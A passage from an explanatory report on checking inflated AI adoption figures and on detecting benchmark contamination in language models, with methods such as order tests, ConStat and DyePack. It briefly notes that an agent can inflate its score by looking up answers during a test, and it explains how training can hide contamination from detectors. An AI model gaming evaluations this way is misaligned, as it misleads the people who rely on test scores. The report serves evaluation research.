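Hodge gives no error rate, and Artemis does not appear to have published one. x402watch's *Wash Filter Methodology* (2026) reports 78.9% agreement between language models on which category a service belongs to, not on whether its buyers are genuine.

The closest thing to a published error rate is in an appendix by Ling and colleagues. Seven people labelled 500 payers as organic, non-organic or ambiguous, based on summaries of the payers' behaviour. The team trained three classifiers on the 438 payers with a clear majority label. The classifiers identified 84–85% of the payers labelled non-organic, but their other reported scores imply that they also flagged 19–27% of those labelled organic as non-organic.

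These rates measure how closely the classifiers matched the opinions of human labellers, which may be wrong. The labellers saw much of the same behavioural data as the classifiers, so if the labellers wrongly treated repetition as a sign that payments were fake, the classifiers would have learned the same mistake.

Another problem is that the classifiers' error rates may not apply outside the labelled sample. By majority vote, the classifiers flagged 88% of the 457,400 unattributed payers. But a test that detects 85% of fake payers should flag only about 85% of a group even if every payer in it is fake. The unattributed payers therefore probably differ from the labelled sample. Ling and colleagues treat the 88% as a soft estimate and exclude it from their main results.

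Researchers could measure false positives more directly by giving their own agents wallets and real tasks, then checking which filters remove those agents' payments. They would need to include agents that use one service at a fixed price on a regular schedule, because these are the honest buyers the current rules are most likely to reject.

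## Can outside evidence expose inflated user, token and revenue figures?

Every x402 payment leaves a public record, but most figures for AI adoption come with no records. If a company announces that it has a billion users, outsiders get only that total, so they can't run digit tests or trace payments. They can only compare it with a number the company doesn't control, such as visits to its website or its suppliers' bills.

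### Comparing trading volume with web traffic

Le Pennec, Fiedler and Ante (2021), in *Wash trading at cryptocurrency exchanges*, applied this idea to crypto. Many traders reach an exchange through its website, so an exchange with more genuine volume should usually have more visits, while faked trades can add volume without any visits.

They sorted exchanges into three groups and used the group they considered honest as their reference class. Leeds (2020), in *Researchers Name & Shame Crypto Exchanges With Artificially Inflated Volume*, gives these members and volumes:

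| Group | Exchanges | Average daily bitcoin–dollar volume |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Bitfinex, Bitstamp, Bittrex, Kraken, Poloniex | About $42 million |
| Inconclusive | Binance, HitBTC, KuCoin, YoBit and others | $170 million |
| Inflated | FCoin, Huobi, OKEx and others | Almost $490 million |

The third group reported 138 times as much volume per page view as the first. In its simplest form, the calculation is

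expected volume = page views × (honest exchanges' volume / honest exchanges' page views)

If an exchange reports k times the honest volume per view, the unexplained share of its volume is 1 − 1/k, which is half when k is 2 and 98% when k is 50. Le Pennec and colleagues concluded that 96–98% of the Ethereum volume on the third group's exchanges was suspect. Comparing volume with the currency held on the exchanges instead gave 72–97%. Leeds also mentions a predicted volume only 50% below the claimed volume for the second and third groups, which is hard to reconcile with the other percentages.

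Honest exchanges can also have few visits for their volume, because professional traders connect their software directly to an exchange and other customers use a mobile app. But when the gap is this large, the conclusion holds even if assumptions about such customers are far off. Suppose an exchange reports 50 times the honest volume per view, and its real customers trade five times as much per view as those elsewhere. The unexplained share of its volume then falls only from 98% to 90%. If the exchange had reported twice the honest volume per view, the same fivefold difference would more than explain the gap.

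The reference class was also doubtful, because Cong and colleagues treated Bitfinex and Bittrex as suspects, and their main estimate was that 51.7% of Bittrex's volume was fake. If some of the "honest" volume was fake, the honest ratio was too high and the method underestimated faking elsewhere. The two approaches agree about FCoin, which failed the digit test badly. *Fake Trading on Crypto Exchanges*, which used tests of trading patterns, likewise found the least fake trading on the exchanges with the most popular websites.

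CoinMarketCap and other ranking sites later added web traffic to their criteria. This gave exchanges a reason to fake visits as well, so traffic is now weaker evidence than it was when only researchers looked at it.

### Which outside figures could check an AI company?

| Evidence | What it can check | Why an honest figure might disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Web and app traffic | Visits and time spent | It misses people who use the model inside another company's product |
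| Card spending | Consumer subscriptions | It misses companies that pay by invoice |
| Surveys | How many people use a product | People forget, or don't notice AI built into other software |
| Supplier bills | How much computing the company bought | Discounts, efficiency gains and the training of new models all change the bill |
| Audited accounts | Revenue | They follow accounting rules that differ from the company's headline measure |

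Each outside source covers only part of what the company counts, so a gap of 20% or 30% between a source's estimate and the company's figure is weak evidence of inflation. If a company claimed 50 million paying subscribers but card data, app stores and surveys all pointed to two million, the claim would be hard to believe. An outsider who suspected that the true number was 42 million couldn't show it with the same sources.

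Readers can sometimes check a company's own figures against one another. In early 2026, OpenAI wrote that people spent four times as much time in ChatGPT as in the next largest AI app, and four times as much as in all others combined. If both are true, the next largest app accounts for nearly all the time spent outside ChatGPT. Even allowing for rounding, people would spend less than 30% as much time in all the smaller apps combined as in the second-largest. That seems unlikely given how many smaller apps there are. The discrepancy could be an honest error, such as a slip in the wording or the use of different sets of apps for the two comparisons.

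### A billion users, counted differently

Suppose 100 people use a chatbot every day, and another 300 use it once a month on random days. The chatbot has 400 monthly users. In a typical week, all 100 regulars and about 70 of the others use it, so it has about 170 weekly users. On a typical day, it has about 110 users. The company could truthfully publish any of these three figures.

OpenAI and Google report users over different periods. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in late February 2026. CTV News quotes its next milestone as "more than one billion active users" of its models, which covers more than ChatGPT and doesn't specify a period. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* then put the total at 1.2 billion weekly users in September. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October. Xinhua's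 *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) shortened this to "1 billion users", omitting the period.

The two companies' user figures are almost equal, but OpenAI's is weekly and Gemini's is monthly. Everyone active in a given week is also active in the month around it, so OpenAI's monthly total must be at least about 1.2 billion. Gemini's weekly total can't exceed its monthly one and is probably well below it. The published figures don't show how far apart the companies are on either measure.

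The number of users can also differ from the number of people. Someone with a work account and a private account may count twice, while a family that shares one account counts as one user. Moltbook's reported 1.5 million agents were registrations, most of them empty.

A third difference is whether users chose to use AI. Google places AI-generated summaries, called AI Overviews, above many ordinary search results, whereas people open AI Mode, a chatbot-like search, on purpose. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, described the two as "one seamless search experience". A company that counted users of such a combined product would include people who only wanted a list of links, many of whom would be missed by a survey of AI search use. AI Mode alone reached 75 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Alphabet Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*.

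The same problem affects tokens. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) gave a rate of seven billion tokens a minute, or about 300 trillion a month, through its API (application programming interface), which customers' software uses to send requests to a model. BitcoinMiningStock gives a total of more than 1.3 quadrillion monthly tokens across all of Google's products and services for the same period, so direct use by API customers was less than a quarter of the total. An investigator who added up every customer's API bill would have missed more than three quarters of the tokens, even though none were fabricated.

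By October 2026, Google's API rate had risen to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, while OpenAI had reported more than 15 billion earlier in the year. These figures are not directly comparable because they come from different dates and the two companies' models split text into tokens differently. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* adds that reasoning tokens increased the totals Google used to publish.

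### Tokenmaxxing at Meta and Amazon

Comparisons with outside sources work best for detecting activity that never happened. They are much less useful for detecting padded activity, as the "tokenmaxxing" trend of 2026 shows.

An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude. It counted the tokens used by more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) cites figures that the news site The Information published that April: employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user "averaged" 281 billion.

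The total averages roughly 24 million tokens per employee per day, six times the threshold Steve Yegge had proposed for serious use of agents. If the top user's 281 billion also covers 30 days, it averages about 108,000 tokens per second. Nobody could type or read that fast, but a large group of agents could reach that rate. It is impossible to tell from the number alone whether they were doing useful work.

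Employees described how they and their colleagues inflated the counts. Some Meta employees left agents running for hours. In *The Pulse*, Gergely quotes a new engineer at Microsoft who worried about seeming to use too little AI, and so asked it questions that the documentation already answered and had it build prototypes only to throw them away. At Salesforce, a tracking tool displayed a minimum expected spend, recently $100 on one coding assistant and $70 on another. Developers there looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average.

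Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and had begun tracking token use on internal leaderboards. The Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* cites employees who said colleagues were running needless tasks through MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents. Amazon had told staff it wouldn't use the token statistics in performance evaluations, but several employees believed managers were watching them anyway.

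The Meta leaderboard disappeared two days after the story broke. Gergely writes that Meta abolished it, but Meta told Munis that the employee had removed it without the company asking. Meta had a separate official dashboard for software engineers. Constantin reports that by June Meta was limiting what staff spent on AI, and AT&T had restricted some employees' access to a coding assistant.

Amazon first restricted who could see the statistics, then in May dropped KiroRank, a leaderboard that a group of employees had made. According to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff that artificially inflated use had cost the company money. Amazon said KiroRank had never been an official tool. It switched to "normalised deployments", which measures how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code and so still depends on someone's judgement of what is meaningful.

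Amazon made a broader change on 27 October, when it published new engineering guidelines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. The guidelines call token counts, adoption rates and the volume of code changes "deeply flawed" as measures of performance, according to Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026). Managers can still use the figures as indicators if they check whether teams that use more AI also deliver more.

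### How much of the use was padding?

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the token use was padding. The 60 trillion figure came from Meta's own data and is probably accurate, although outsiders know it only through press reports. The evidence of padding comes from what a few employees told journalists about themselves and their colleagues. Their accounts establish that padding happened at several companies, but not whether it made up 2% or 50% of those companies' tokens. The reports don't give a total for Amazon.

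The cost is also an estimate. Gergely estimates that Meta's tokens would cost about $900 million at Anthropic's public rates, or roughly $15 per million tokens. Munis prices the top user's tokens at $5 per million, and the company's total would be about $300 million at that rate. Gergely suspects that a discount could have brought the bill closer to $100 million. Neither Meta nor its suppliers have published an invoice, which would show the actual cost.

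These estimates limit how much Meta's padding could have distorted the apparent demand for AI. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the analyst Gil Luria's estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualized revenue of over $70 billion in May. Even if every token Meta used was padding and all the money went to those two companies, Meta's use would be about 15% of that revenue at $900 million a month, and under 2% at $100 million a month. Luria regarded the revenue as real economic activity and doubted that the large technology companies supplied a disproportionate share of it.

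A test for fake accounts would find nothing here. The accounts belong to real employees with ordinary work histories, so they wouldn't match StarScout's low-activity signature. They don't need to act in lockstep, since each employee can waste tokens on a different task. The employer pays the supplier and doesn't get the money back, whereas the wallet that funded lnpay's buyers did. Comparing the dashboard with the supplier's bill would only confirm the token count.

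An employer has better options because it can see more than the totals. Salesforce could look for bunching, an unusually large number of people just above a target. Suppose that about 100 employees would normally fall into each $20 band of monthly spending, but 40 spend between $150 and $170, and 160 spend between $170 and $190. Then about 60 people probably raised their spending to clear a $170 minimum. This would be good evidence that the target changed behaviour, but not that the extra use was worthless, because some of the 60 may have found a good use for the tool once they had to try it.

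Reading the prompts is more direct. Engineers told Gergely that the wasteful work at the top of Meta's leaderboard was obvious to anyone who looked at the trajectories. At Shopify, the head of engineering asks the biggest spenders what they are building, and the company cuts off access when someone's daily spending jumps. Some of those jumps came from runaway agents, an honest error that would look much like padding in a table of totals.

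Employers could also compare token use and output before and after they remove a leaderboard. If token use fell by 40% and output stayed the same, much of the lost use was probably padding. The comparison would need a period without new spending caps or new models, and 2026 had few such periods. High spending alone is poor evidence of padding. Uber reportedly used up its annual budget for Anthropic's coding assistant by April because the tool spread faster than expected, and Tech Times UK points out that this doesn't show the money was wasted.

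### What exposed allegedly invented customers and revenue?

Some companies are accused of inventing customers, automation or sales outright. An indictment or a regulator's complaint does not prove its allegations. None of the best-known cases appears to have started with a statistical test.

Joonko, a hiring startup, said it used AI to help employers find candidates from underrepresented groups. In June 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Joonko's founder, alleging that the founder had falsely told investors that the company had more than 100 customers, over $1 million in revenue and more than 100,000 active job candidates, and had supplied made-up testimonials. According to the complaint, when a suspicious investor confronted the founder, the founder responded with falsified bank statements and forged contracts. Calling a few of the supposed customers would have tested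 the claim about customers better than any document from the company.

Federal prosecutors alleged in January 2025 that the founder of GameOn, a San Francisco chatbot company, and the founder's wife had taken part in a scheme that used fake audit reports and bank statements and cost investors more than $60 million. If the allegations are correct, an investor who compared GameOn's revenue claims with its supposedly audited accounts would have found that they matched. Accounts are independent evidence only if the investor confirms with the auditor that they are genuine.

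In April 2025, Manhattan prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud, alleging that the founder had promoted the app as automated when its automation rate, the share of purchases that software completed without human help, was effectively zero. Contractors in the Philippines allegedly placed the orders by hand. The Information had reported on the app's reliance on human workers in 2022. The customers and purchases were real, so neither card data nor a count of transactions would have exposed the alleged deception.

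Builder.ai, a London company that sold AI-assisted app development, cut its own 2024 revenue figure from about $220 million to roughly a quarter of that after new management brought in auditors. It entered insolvency in 2025. Bloomberg reported that Builder.ai and an Indian company, VerSe, had for years billed each other for similar amounts. VerSe denied this allegation, which has been neither admitted nor proved in court.

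Mutual billing of this kind would resemble wash trading. If two companies each invoice the other for $10 million and deliver nothing, both can report $10 million in sales although neither has gained any money. Bank statements would show each payment and each company's revenue would match its invoices, so an auditor would have to examine both sides of the arrangement and check what each had delivered.

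## Can an outsider show that a model has seen the test?

Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data for the test questions, because most developers keep that data private. They have to look instead for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour, or compare its score on the test with its score on questions it can't have seen.

Contamination can easily happen by accident, since developers train models on text from the web and many benchmarks are public. For *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine for 46 terabytes of such text and searched it for the test sets of 24 benchmarks. Twelve had a notable share of their content there, up to 40% for SQuAD, a reading test. But for reading tests the team searched for the passages instead of the questions, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so copies are bound to be online. The search also can't establish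 whether any particular developer trained on a question, only that one could have.

There are four main ways to test the model itself. Each relies on an assumption about how a clean model, one that has not trained on the test, would behave.

| Test | What the tester needs | Expected result for a clean model | Common cause of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question order | Probabilities for text the tester supplies | The published order is no more probable than a shuffled one | The published order is not arbitrary |
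| Completion | A model that will continue a piece of text | It can't reproduce the rest of a question | The ending is easy to guess |
| Dataset inference | Token probabilities, and similar questions the model has not seen | Both sets of questions are equally predictable | The two sets differ in style or difficulty |
| Fresh questions | Only the model's answers | It scores as well on new questions, after allowing for difficulty | The new questions test something slightly different |

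### Question order

Most benchmarks are files with their questions in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has not trained on the file should not assign it a higher probability than other orders, but a model that has trained on the file may have memorised which question follows which.

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a test. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying these together gives the probability of a whole file. The simplest version of the test compares the published order with m random shuffles:

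p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

Here k is the number of shuffles more probable than the published order. If there are 99 shuffles and none is more probable, p is 1%. A clean model would produce such a result only about once in a hundred tries, whatever its other properties, because the published order is just another random order to it. Few tests of any AI metric have a guarantee like this, and it doesn't depend on finding other models known to be clean.

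A very small p-value would require an enormous number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues split the file into 50 parts. For each part, they measured how much more probable the published order was than the average shuffle. They used a t-test to check whether the average difference was above zero.

The test's power was measured on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. The test missed all three sets that appeared only once. For the sets that appeared ten times or more, the p-values were below one in ten billion. In further trials, the threshold for detection was around four copies.

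The guarantee fails if the published order has a pattern, such as numbered questions or duplicates next to each other. MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, consists of 57 subject files. The test flagged 14 of them for models that could not have been trained on them. One of these models was older than MMLU, and another was trained only on medical papers. Oren and colleagues dropped those files. Benchmark owners can avoid the problem by shuffling their questions before publication and saying that they did.

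The team also checked LLaMA 2, Mistral 7B and two older models against eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. Mistral 7B had a p-value of 0.001 on one set of science questions, which is borderline given how many tests the team ran. A clean result is limited evidence that a model hasn't seen a benchmark, because the test detects only copies with the original wording and order. The test also needs probabilities that many commercial services don't provide.

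### Finishing a question

In a completion test, the tester gives the model the first part of a question and checks whether it can write the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) cites earlier work in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model, was given 60% of each problem in the MATH-500 benchmark and reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time. It almost never did so with problems published after its training.

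To measure how often the test wrongly flags models that haven't seen the problems, Anand ran it on seven models with 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The models never completed a problem exactly when given the first 40% or 60% of it, but they did so in 8.6% of attempts when given the first 80%. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n". That request may be all that remains after the first 80%, and a model can guess it without having seen the problem before.

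Three of the seven models might have trained on the 2025 problems. But no model could have seen the 2026 problems, and the completion rate for those was still 6.2%, with every model completing at least one. Because these rates are per attempt, completing a few of 60 problems after seeing 80% of each is roughly what we would expect from a model that had not trained on them. No model completed a problem after seeing 60% of it, but with only 420 attempts, the true rate could be as high as 0.9%.

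Some testers also count near matches. Anand examined one such measure and found false positive rates of 2.1% when models were shown 60% of a problem and 13.1% when they were shown 80%. On MATH-500, it flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of the problems with eight words or fewer left to complete, but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25. Anand suggests leaving at least 15 words and giving the same problems to models from other developers. If unrelated models can also finish a problem, it is probably just predictable. The corrected test gives much better evidence that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had seen some of MATH-500, because it flagged that model on 11.4% of the problems and each of the five models outside its family on at most 1.6%.

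It is harder to measure how many contaminated models the test misses. Anand tried with Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data. That data had no searchable index, so Anand searched the training data of Olmo 3's predecessor and found 15-word excerpts from about half of the MATH-500 problems that were long enough to check. But the looser measure flagged Olmo 3 on only 1 of 28 problems that appeared in the predecessor's general web text, and on 16 of 163 that appeared nowhere in the predecessor's data. The flags therefore seem to reflect predictable endings more than memory. They don't give a clear estimate of how often the test detects contamination, because Olmo 3's developers had removed benchmark questions from some stages of its training.

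### Dataset inference and its false alarms

Text that a model trained on tends to be slightly more predictable to it than similar text it hasn't seen. The difference is usually too small to show whether the model saw a single question, but it can become detectable over a thousand. Dataset inference compares the suspect questions with a second set that the model has certainly not seen. It computes several measures of predictability from the token probabilities and uses half of the questions to learn how best to combine them. It then uses the other half to test whether the suspect set is more predictable than the unseen one.

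Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried this method and two alternatives on 25 models:

- Post-hoc dataset inference is for testers who have no unseen questions. It has another model write imitations of the suspect text and uses those instead.
- CoDeC shows the model another question from the same benchmark before each suspect one. This usually helps a clean model, because it reveals the benchmark's format and vocabulary. CoDeC counts how often it makes the model's predictions worse, which suggests that the model already knew the benchmark.

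Only 201 of 335 outcomes were correct in cases where the team knew the right answer, counting inconclusive results as failures. The totals for each method are sums from the team's tables.

| Method | Correct outcomes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 105 of 144 (73%) | It mistakes other differences between the two sets for signs of training |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | 25 of 47 (53%) | A benchmark has too little text to produce good imitations |
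| CoDeC | 71 of 144 (49%) | It gives similar scores to seen and unseen parts of the same dataset |

These percentages are less impressive than they look. Many benchmarks have one part that developers may train on and another that is only for testing. OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series, was trained on the training part of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not on either part of MMLU or of DROP, another reading test. For all three sizes of the model, dataset inference correctly flagged GSM8K's training part but also wrongly flagged those of MMLU and DROP. That made six false alarms in the 15 cases where the model had not been trained on the data. Dataset inference was right in 12 of 18 cases overall, whereas always answering "not trained on this" would have been right in 15.

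The likely cause is distribution shift, meaning the two sets differ for reasons unrelated to the model's training. Suppose a benchmark's writers produce the training questions first, using common names and round numbers, then write more varied test questions. The training questions will be more predictable for any language model, even one that has seen neither set. Judging a young exchange by Coinbase's customers has the same weakness, because the young exchange's customers may trade differently.

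When the two sets matched well, dataset inference did much better. For Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public, Zarzecki and colleagues compared texts the models had trained on with held-out texts from the same sources. The method was right in 28 of 32 cases and raised no false alarms. A benchmark's owner could create similar conditions by writing all the questions together and keeping a random half private, but someone who has only the published half can't.

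The alternatives failed for different reasons. CoDeC flagged all 32 Pythia cases, although the models had trained on only half of them. Post-hoc dataset inference trained its generator on only about 2,000 texts from each source, and the resulting imitations were so poor that a program could usually tell them from the real text without using the suspect model. With a generator trained on far more text, the method was right in 23 of the 32 cases, up from 12, but few benchmarks contain that much text.

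Zarzecki and colleagues also applied dataset inference to models whose developers don't fully disclose their training data. On the training part of GSM8K, the method flagged every model family except Google's Gemma 3, and they infer that Google probably didn't train on that part. The flags on the other families are only suggestive, given the false alarms on OLMo 2. Training on that part of the benchmark is also legitimate.

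### Fresh questions

A more direct approach is to write new questions as hard as the old ones and see whether the score drops. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. For their new test, GSM1k, people wrote 1,205 problems without help from any language model.

The comparison is fair only if the new problems are as hard as the originals, so the team matched the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers. It also made three checks:

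- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.
- Two models that had trained only on data from before GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

The largest drop in accuracy was about 8 percentage points. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Models with larger drops also tended to assign higher probabilities to the text of GSM8K, which supports contamination as a partial explanation.

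A drop in one model's score can also be due to chance. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on both GSM8K's 1,319 test problems and GSM1k's 1,205, its two scores will differ by more than about 3 points in one comparison out of 20. Zhang and colleagues therefore put more weight on patterns across whole families of models.

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, developed a way to make such comparisons when the two sets are not equally hard. They define contamination by its effect, so a model counts as contaminated if its score on the benchmark is higher than its ability on similar questions would predict. The estimated inflation is

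δ = S − H(R)

where S is the model's score on the benchmark, R is its score on a comparison set, and H is a curve that predicts one from the other. They fitted the curve to the scores of 20 well-known models. In their example, a model scores 60% on an easier comparison set, which predicts 37% on the benchmark. If it actually scores 72%, the estimated inflation is 35 points. ConStat then repeats the calculation many times with random resamples of the questions and reference models to see whether chance could explain the gap.

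The comparison set can consist of reworded versions of the same questions, new questions of the same kind, or a different benchmark for the same skill. To measure ConStat's power, the team deliberately contaminated 61 models. ConStat caught 60 of them using new questions, and the score of the one it missed was inflated by only about 6 points. Using reworded questions, it caught 41 of the 46 models that had trained on the original wording, but this method can fail badly when a model trains on reworded questions. One Llama 2 model that did so gained about 50 points on GSM8K. ConStat detected none of that gain using reworded questions, but estimated it at 56 points using new ones. Every model in this trial was contaminated, so the trial gives no false-positive rate.

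Using a different benchmark for comparison is risky. When ConStat used MathQA, a multiple-choice test, it estimated that the GSM8K score of Microsoft's small model Phi-2 was inflated by 39 points. Phi-2 scored only 6 points lower on GSM1k, which matches GSM8K far more closely. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that their estimate was so large because Phi-2 had learned to work through problems step by step, while their MathQA test required it to choose an option immediately.

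Two tests can also disagree without either being wrong. ConStat found that Mistral 7B's score on GSM8K was about 8 points too high, while the order test found no sign that the model had seen the file (p = 0.51). Mistral 7B may have trained on copies with different wording or order, which the order test can't detect.

An inflated score doesn't prove that the test questions were in the training data. ConStat found inflation of about 7 points on GSM8K in three models at the top of a public leaderboard. Dekoninck and colleagues point out that the leaderboard had thousands of entries, and that developers often choose between versions of a model by their benchmark scores. Choosing the version that happened to score highest is selective reporting, and it can inflate a score without contamination. An agent can also inflate its score by looking up answers during the test.

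The reference models may themselves be contaminated, in which case ConStat measures only how much more contaminated the tested model is. New questions can also leak. To test commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had to send the GSM1k problems to the developers' servers, so they held some problems back in case the rest leaked. And once a model gets nearly everything right on both the old and new questions, its two scores can't differ by much. The best models were starting to reach that level on GSM8K by mid-2024.

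### How later training hides the traces

Developers usually train a model in several stages, and the later ones can remove signs of contamination without removing the boost to test scores. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on test questions while teaching them to reason step by step. Existing detectors could detect this contamination to some extent. The team then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Even a short period of this training weakened the signs of contamination, while the scores stayed inflated.

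Most detectors rely on a difference between the token probabilities for seen and unseen questions, and reinforcement learning made that difference smaller. Reinforcement learning is a routine stage in building a reasoning model, so a developer who accidentally contaminated a model could also hide the evidence without meaning to.

Wang and colleagues also took models that could already reason well and contaminated them in the last step of training. Most detectors then did little better than guessing. The models had become more confident on similar unseen questions too, so the seen ones no longer stood out. A test with fresh questions doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it should still reveal an inflated score. The exception is when the improvement carries over to the new questions, which would mean the model has learned something useful.

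Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, may also hide traces of contamination. DeepSeek made two of the models in Anand's study by training Qwen2.5-Math models on the outputs of its own reasoning model. The larger one started from the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had completed more than half of the MATH-500 problems. After correction for predictable endings, the completion test flagged the two distilled models on only 0.2–3.4% of the problems. Anand says this is consistent with the test missing contamination but doesn't prove that it did, because nobody has measured whether the distilled models still benefit from what the original had seen.

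### How many questions does a test need?

A contamination test that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have detected contamination had there been any. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) gives a formula for the number of benchmark questions needed for that. The formula applies to tests that score each question and average the scores, as many tests based on token probabilities do.

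The formula depends on the score's efficacy, e, which describes how well it separates seen questions from unseen ones:

e = |average for seen questions − average for unseen questions| / standard deviation for unseen questions

If e is 0.5 and the scores follow a bell curve, the average seen question scores higher than about 69% of unseen ones. The number of questions needed is then approximately

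m ≈ ((1.645 + 0.842) / (α × e))²

where α is the share of the benchmark that the model saw. The 1.645 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.842 sets the power at 80%. If the model saw 10% of the benchmark and e is 0.5, the test needs (2.487 / 0.05)², or about 2,470 questions. If the model saw only 5%, it needs four times as many.

The same formula gives the smallest share that a benchmark of a given size can reveal:

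α ≈ 2.487 / (e × √m)

With 500 questions and an efficacy of 0.5, the smallest detectable share is about 22%. If the model saw 10% of the questions, the test would detect it only about 30% of the time. These figures assume that the tester knows exactly the average score on unseen questions. If the tester has to estimate that average from another 500 questions, the smallest detectable share rises to about 31%.

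Efficacy depends on what the model saw. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on four copies of each of 200 questions and compared it with a model that had not seen them. On a scale similar to efficacy, the gap between seen and unseen questions was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for questions with their words reordered. The gap was about zero for answers without questions, and no number of questions would be enough to detect that kind of exposure. These figures come from one small model and one benchmark, so the gaps could be quite different for a large commercial model.

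The formula is approximate and failed when it gave small sample sizes. Shihab and colleagues checked it on nine combinations of model and text. In each, the model had trained on a random half of the text, so the seen and unseen halves were otherwise alike. The calculated sample sizes should have given 80% power, but the actual power ranged from 1% to 74%. Where they could measure the shortfall, the calculated size was typically about 60% of what was needed. They suspect that averages of so few scores don't follow a bell curve and that their significance test was too cautious, but they didn't separate the two causes.

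The team got better results by simulating the planned test on questions whose status they already knew. The simulations gave sample sizes with 79–92% power in eight of nine cases and no recommended size in the other. The formula may be more accurate for larger samples. In another experiment, it gave sample sizes of 208 to 371 questions, and the test reached 80% power at 256 or 512, the next larger sizes the team tried.

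An outsider often can't use either method, because both need some examples that the suspect model is known to have seen and some that it is known not to have seen. For a closed model, the outsider can only make a range of assumptions about how well the method works and report what it could have detected under each.

### Markers planted before release

The owner of a benchmark can make detection easier by planting something in it that a model couldn't produce without having seen the benchmark. The simplest marker is a canary string, a long random code in the benchmark's files. Developers can search for the code and remove those files from their training data. If a model later produces the code, the files were probably in its training data or in its prompt.

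False alarms are extremely unlikely. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether agents discriminate, uses a 28-character code with 16 possibilities for each character, so the chance that random text matches it at a given position is about 2 in 10³⁴. The paper also reports that none of 528 texts that models wrote without seeing the code triggered a flag. It warns that the lack of a flag is only weak evidence that a model has not seen the test, because a model can learn from paraphrased questions that no longer carry the code. Someone who copies a question into a forum has little reason to copy the code too.

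A watermark spreads the marker through the wording of the questions. The benchmark's owner has a language model rephrase each question, slightly favouring words chosen with a secret key, then checks whether a suspect model favours the same words. The marker survives when someone copies the questions without the rest of the file, though another rewording could weaken it.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, developed a marker with a false-positive rate that anyone can calculate. It is named after the packs of dye that banks hide among banknotes, and it works as follows for a test with ten answer options:

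1. The owner writes eight distinctive phrases, such as a reminder to trust your intuition.
2. For each phrase, the owner picks one of the ten options at random.
3. The owner adds each phrase to a group of questions and lists the chosen option as the correct answer to all of them, whether or not it is.
4. After release, a tester gives a suspect model the marked questions and notes which option it chooses most often for each phrase.
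5. The tester counts how many of these eight choices match the owner's.

A model that trained on the published answers may have learned to connect the phrases with the options. A clean model has a one in ten chance of matching each phrase. This is true even if it always picks option A when unsure, because the owner chose the options at random without reference to the model. The probability of at least seven matches is therefore

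P = 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ = 0.00000073

or 7.3 in ten million. With only one phrase, a clean model would match 10% of the time, so a single marker would be useless as evidence.

Cheng and colleagues tried this on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They trained five models on the marked test, and each then matched at least seven of the eight phrases. Before this training, none had matched more than one. The results were weaker for open-ended questions, where the markers were opening phrases instead of answer options, and one contaminated model matched only four of eight. The paper lists the chance of an uncontaminated model matching at least four as 5.02%, but its formula gives 0.50%.

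The guarantee covers only false accusations. DyePack can still miss a contaminated model that didn't learn the markers well enough. This trial trained models directly on the marked test, which makes the markers unusually easy to learn. A developer who discovers the phrases can also remove the marked questions.

Using DyePack has several costs for a benchmark:

- In the trial, a tenth of the questions carried markers and so no longer measured ability. For a competition with only 30 problems, a tenth would allow at most three phrases, and a clean model would match all three once in a thousand times.
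- The published answers are partly wrong. An honest model that gets 90% on the real questions would score only about 82% on the whole file, because it would match the marked answers just 10% of the time.
- The owner has to keep the marked questions secret, so outside researchers can't exclude them and reproduce the official score.
- The owner has to plant the markers before release, so they can't protect copies of a benchmark that are already public.

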